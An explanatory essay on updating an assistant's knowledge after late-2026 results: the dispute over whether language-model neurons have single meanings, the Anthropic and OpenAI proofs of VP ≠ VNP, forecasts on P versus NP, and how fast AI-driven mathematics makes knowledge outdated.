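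The 90% figure is rough and comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses the auditor includes and on what counts as one job. Counting poles rather than neurons also makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

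In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study of another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used each description to distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text. It was 95% accurate, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

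Anthropic published a separate study the same month, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). It examined both what makes each neuron fire and what the neuron adds to the model's output. It found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

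One of their examples shows why the two sides can disagree about the same neuron. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes computer security with the Bible if we judge it by its inputs, but has one simple meaning if we judge it by its output.

### Replies, and the range before and after

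Some specialists were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. That could be true even if most neurons have clear meanings, because understanding a model's internals also requires knowing how millions of neurons work together.

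*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is a reply with new data. It measures how many neurons 23 open models need for each piece of text to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%, the increase in the Goodfire study. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needs about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. An explanation of one prediction would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron in it were easy to interpret.

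testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the labs can tell whether the techniques apply to models with secret designs. It considers it reasonable to expect that at least some of the work will carry over.

With the question worded as "Do most single neurons in a language model have one understandable meaning?", the range changes like this:

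| Answer | Mid-2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No, most mix unrelated concepts, so researchers need extracted features | Standard view | Reasonable, with less weight than before |
| Yes, most have one main meaning, so researchers can study them directly | Not listed | Added provisionally |
| It is too early to say, because the results cover a few open models and depend on what counts as one meaning | Not listed | Added |

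The new evidence is enough to add a position, because the standard for adding one accepts low-certainty evidence from traceable data, but it does not meet the stricter standard for dropping one. Cammarata is also an author of the Goodfire technical paper, so the two Goodfire works are not fully independent. Shone and Dunlap come from another organisation and used another model, but they measured something different, so their result supports the 90% estimate but does not replicate it.

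The older findings also still hold for what they measured. Neurons do fire on unrelated inputs, and the 2023 study examined a small one-layer model, which may differ from a model with 32 billion parameters. Extracted features and other trained tools remain useful. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

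### What an assistant needs for the neuron question

Without search, a model with a mid-2026 cutoff would probably answer that neurons are polysemantic, explain superposition and recommend a sparse autoencoder. It might mention the paper by Arora and colleagues, which came out before the cutoff, but its training data would also include years of work on features. The answer would still be within the range of reasonable positions, but it would wrongly present one of them as the accepted one.

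Retrieval has to return the two Goodfire works, the Anthropic studies and the replies. Each position needs its own search, because "superposition" or "sparse autoencoder" will return more of the older view, and "neuron basis" or "interpretable neurons" more of the newer one. The label on Cammarata's essay should say that 90% is a preliminary estimate for one model. The label on the 2023 paper should say that later work disputes its conclusion about neurons, but should not call the paper "superseded".

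The assistant may never run a search if the user doesn't ask about neurons. For example, a user might ask for code to find out why a model gave a certain answer, and the assistant would probably start by loading a sparse autoencoder. Until the assistant has learned about the dispute in training, an operator can instruct it to consider neurons as well as features for such tasks.

The developer should not train the model to treat the newer view as fact until independent teams have repeated the estimate on more models, with a definition of "one meaning" fixed in advance. General retraining will expose the model to the debate anyway, along with many posts about one viral essay that add no new evidence.

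### A proof about adding and multiplying

The complexity question concerns two ways to combine the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both multiply one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign, while the permanent adds them all. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) works through the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. Its determinant is 0 and its permanent is 450.

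A table with n rows has n! products, which is more than two billion billion for 20 rows. The determinant has shortcuts that take only about n³ steps, because many of its terms cancel. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none for a method that only adds and multiplies. Such a method is an algebraic circuit, which may reuse any intermediate result. VP is the class of polynomial formulas that have circuits of reasonable size, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of n. (The formulas themselves may also have only moderately many variables and a moderate degree.) VNP is the class of formulas that one can write as

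f(x) = Σ g(x, e)

where g is in VP and the sum runs over every string e of zeros and ones of moderate length. There are exponentially many such strings, so adding the terms one by one takes far too long. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that no circuit of reasonable size computes the permanent.

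Anthropic released a proof on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released another later that day. Both came with versions in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum circuit sizes they establish. Anthropic's is at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. With logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the power c(log n)^(1/3). That power grows without limit, so the bound eventually overtakes n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. It grows very slowly, though. Ignoring c, the power reaches only 3 when n is about 134 million.

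The best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than the proven lower bound. Whether VP equals VNP is settled, but how large a circuit for the permanent must be is still open between those limits. The result also has an exception in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

A maintainer can immediately mark the main question as answered and remove "VP equals VNP" from the range of reasonable positions. Two companies produced formal proofs, and specialists have explained the theorem in Valiant's terms, so the formal statements very probably match the conjecture.

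### Why P versus NP stays open

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains it with the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships, but finding such a group seems to require trying an enormous number of combinations.

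VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it. An ordinary program can manipulate the individual bits of a number, while an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, so limits on such circuits may be little evidence of limits on ordinary programs. Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford made a similar judgment, telling New Scientist that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, according to the Chinese report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

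Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, but they disagree about how near a proof is. Two days after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". His immediate reason was another OpenAI result, which showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). The AI had to prove that no faster method exists, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

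On 3 December, Fortnow predicted that no proof would come in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. A commenter named Patrick objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. Patrick compared P versus NP to Kepler's conjecture about packing spheres, which people eventually proved even though it also required ruling out infinitely many possibilities.

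Aaronson reasons mostly from how quickly comparable problems have been solved, and Fortnow from the lack of a method for this one. The recent proofs concern restricted kinds of arithmetic, so they don't remove Fortnow's objection, but they weaken any forecast based on how long similar problems used to take. An assistant should report both forecasts, with their dates, and keep them separate from the question of whether P equals NP.

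Aaronson has published an unusually clear record of how his confidence in P ≠ NP has changed. It fell from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slow certain searches must be, and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. The odds fell by a factor of 1.7 and then rose by a factor of 1.3, so neither change requires new wording under the rule that the odds must double or halve.

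The same figures illustrate the gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving the range. If a panel of specialists had shared Aaronson's probabilities, P = NP would have gone from 3% to 5% and then to 4%. It would have entered the range at 5% and stayed there at 4%, because a listed position leaves only when its probability falls below 2%.

### What an assistant needs for the two complexity questions

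A model with a mid-2026 cutoff would probably describe VP versus VNP as open, with specialists expecting the two to differ. That expectation is right, but the problem is no longer open. The model might also present geometric complexity theory, a programme that uses advanced algebra and geometry, as a leading route to a proof. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and Fortnow does not know what this means for the programme. The model would correctly describe P versus NP as open, although its training data couldn't show whether that was still true.

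For VP versus VNP, retrieval only needs to supply a short note with the theorem, the date, the two proofs and the exception for arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It should also include the fact that P versus NP remains open. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) lists the belief that the new result settles P ≠ NP as a common mix-up, and a model could make the same mistake. The assistant should search every time P versus NP itself comes up.

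Retraining matters more for questions that don't name the conjecture. An assistant might suggest VP versus VNP to a student who asks for open problems in algebra, or overlook the techniques in the new papers when it plans a proof. The next model trained on late-2026 text should do better, and the maintainer can remove the note once that model passes a test without search.

The change records for the two revisions could look like this:

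| Field | Neurons | VP versus VNP |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Most neurons have one main meaning | VP ≠ VNP |
| Old status | Not listed | Open conjecture |
| New status | Provisional, low certainty, listed beside the older view | Proved |
| Evidence | Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues, from one company; Shone and Dunlap, from another | Separate Lean-checked proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Date of evidence | October and November 2026 | 23 November 2026 |
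| What would reverse it | Independent audits of several large models find that most neurons have unrelated meanings | Both formal statements turn out to differ from Valiant's conjecture |

The neuron record also needs a date for its next review, perhaps in three months. The theorem's separate entry on circuit size needs one too, since someone may improve the bounds at any time. The theorem itself doesn't need a review date, because a proved theorem doesn't become less certain over time.

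### What a six-month lag costs in mathematics

VP versus VNP is one of many questions that changed status in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a full year was four.

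In early December, a model with six-month-old knowledge would therefore have wrongly classified 32 of those 100 problems as open. At the earlier record pace, the same lag would have produced about two such errors.

Halving the lag would probably prevent fewer than half of the errors, because many of the results came in October and November. Looking things up more often helps more. If changes continued at the rate of the past six months, a maintainer who wanted at most a 10% chance that each problem's status was outdated would have to check the list about every seven weeks. The same tolerance gave an interval of 1.8 years for medical reviews.

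Famous problems attract more effort than obscure ones, so the rate for a typical open problem is probably lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release fully solved 63% of its 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions from roughly 4,000 problems, or 6%. The assistant should still call the 100 or so problems with only special cases settled "open", but it should mention the progress. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, so the others would first get provisional entries.

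An outdated status for one conjecture can also make other answers wrong. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which, according to Aaronson (2026), implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to approximate beyond a certain point. A model with a mid-2026 cutoff would add "if the conjecture is true" to each of those results, a condition that is no longer needed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has the opposite effect, because results that assumed it are no longer supported. A maintainer therefore has to list which entries depend on which conjectures.

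Documents can become outdated almost as quickly as models. The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N measurements. On 6 October, OpenAI published a very slightly faster method. On 24 November, it proved that the number of steps needed, for circuits built from simple linear operations, is close to N times the square root of log N. A note added to an assistant's collection in October was correct about the best known method for seven weeks before it needed replacing.
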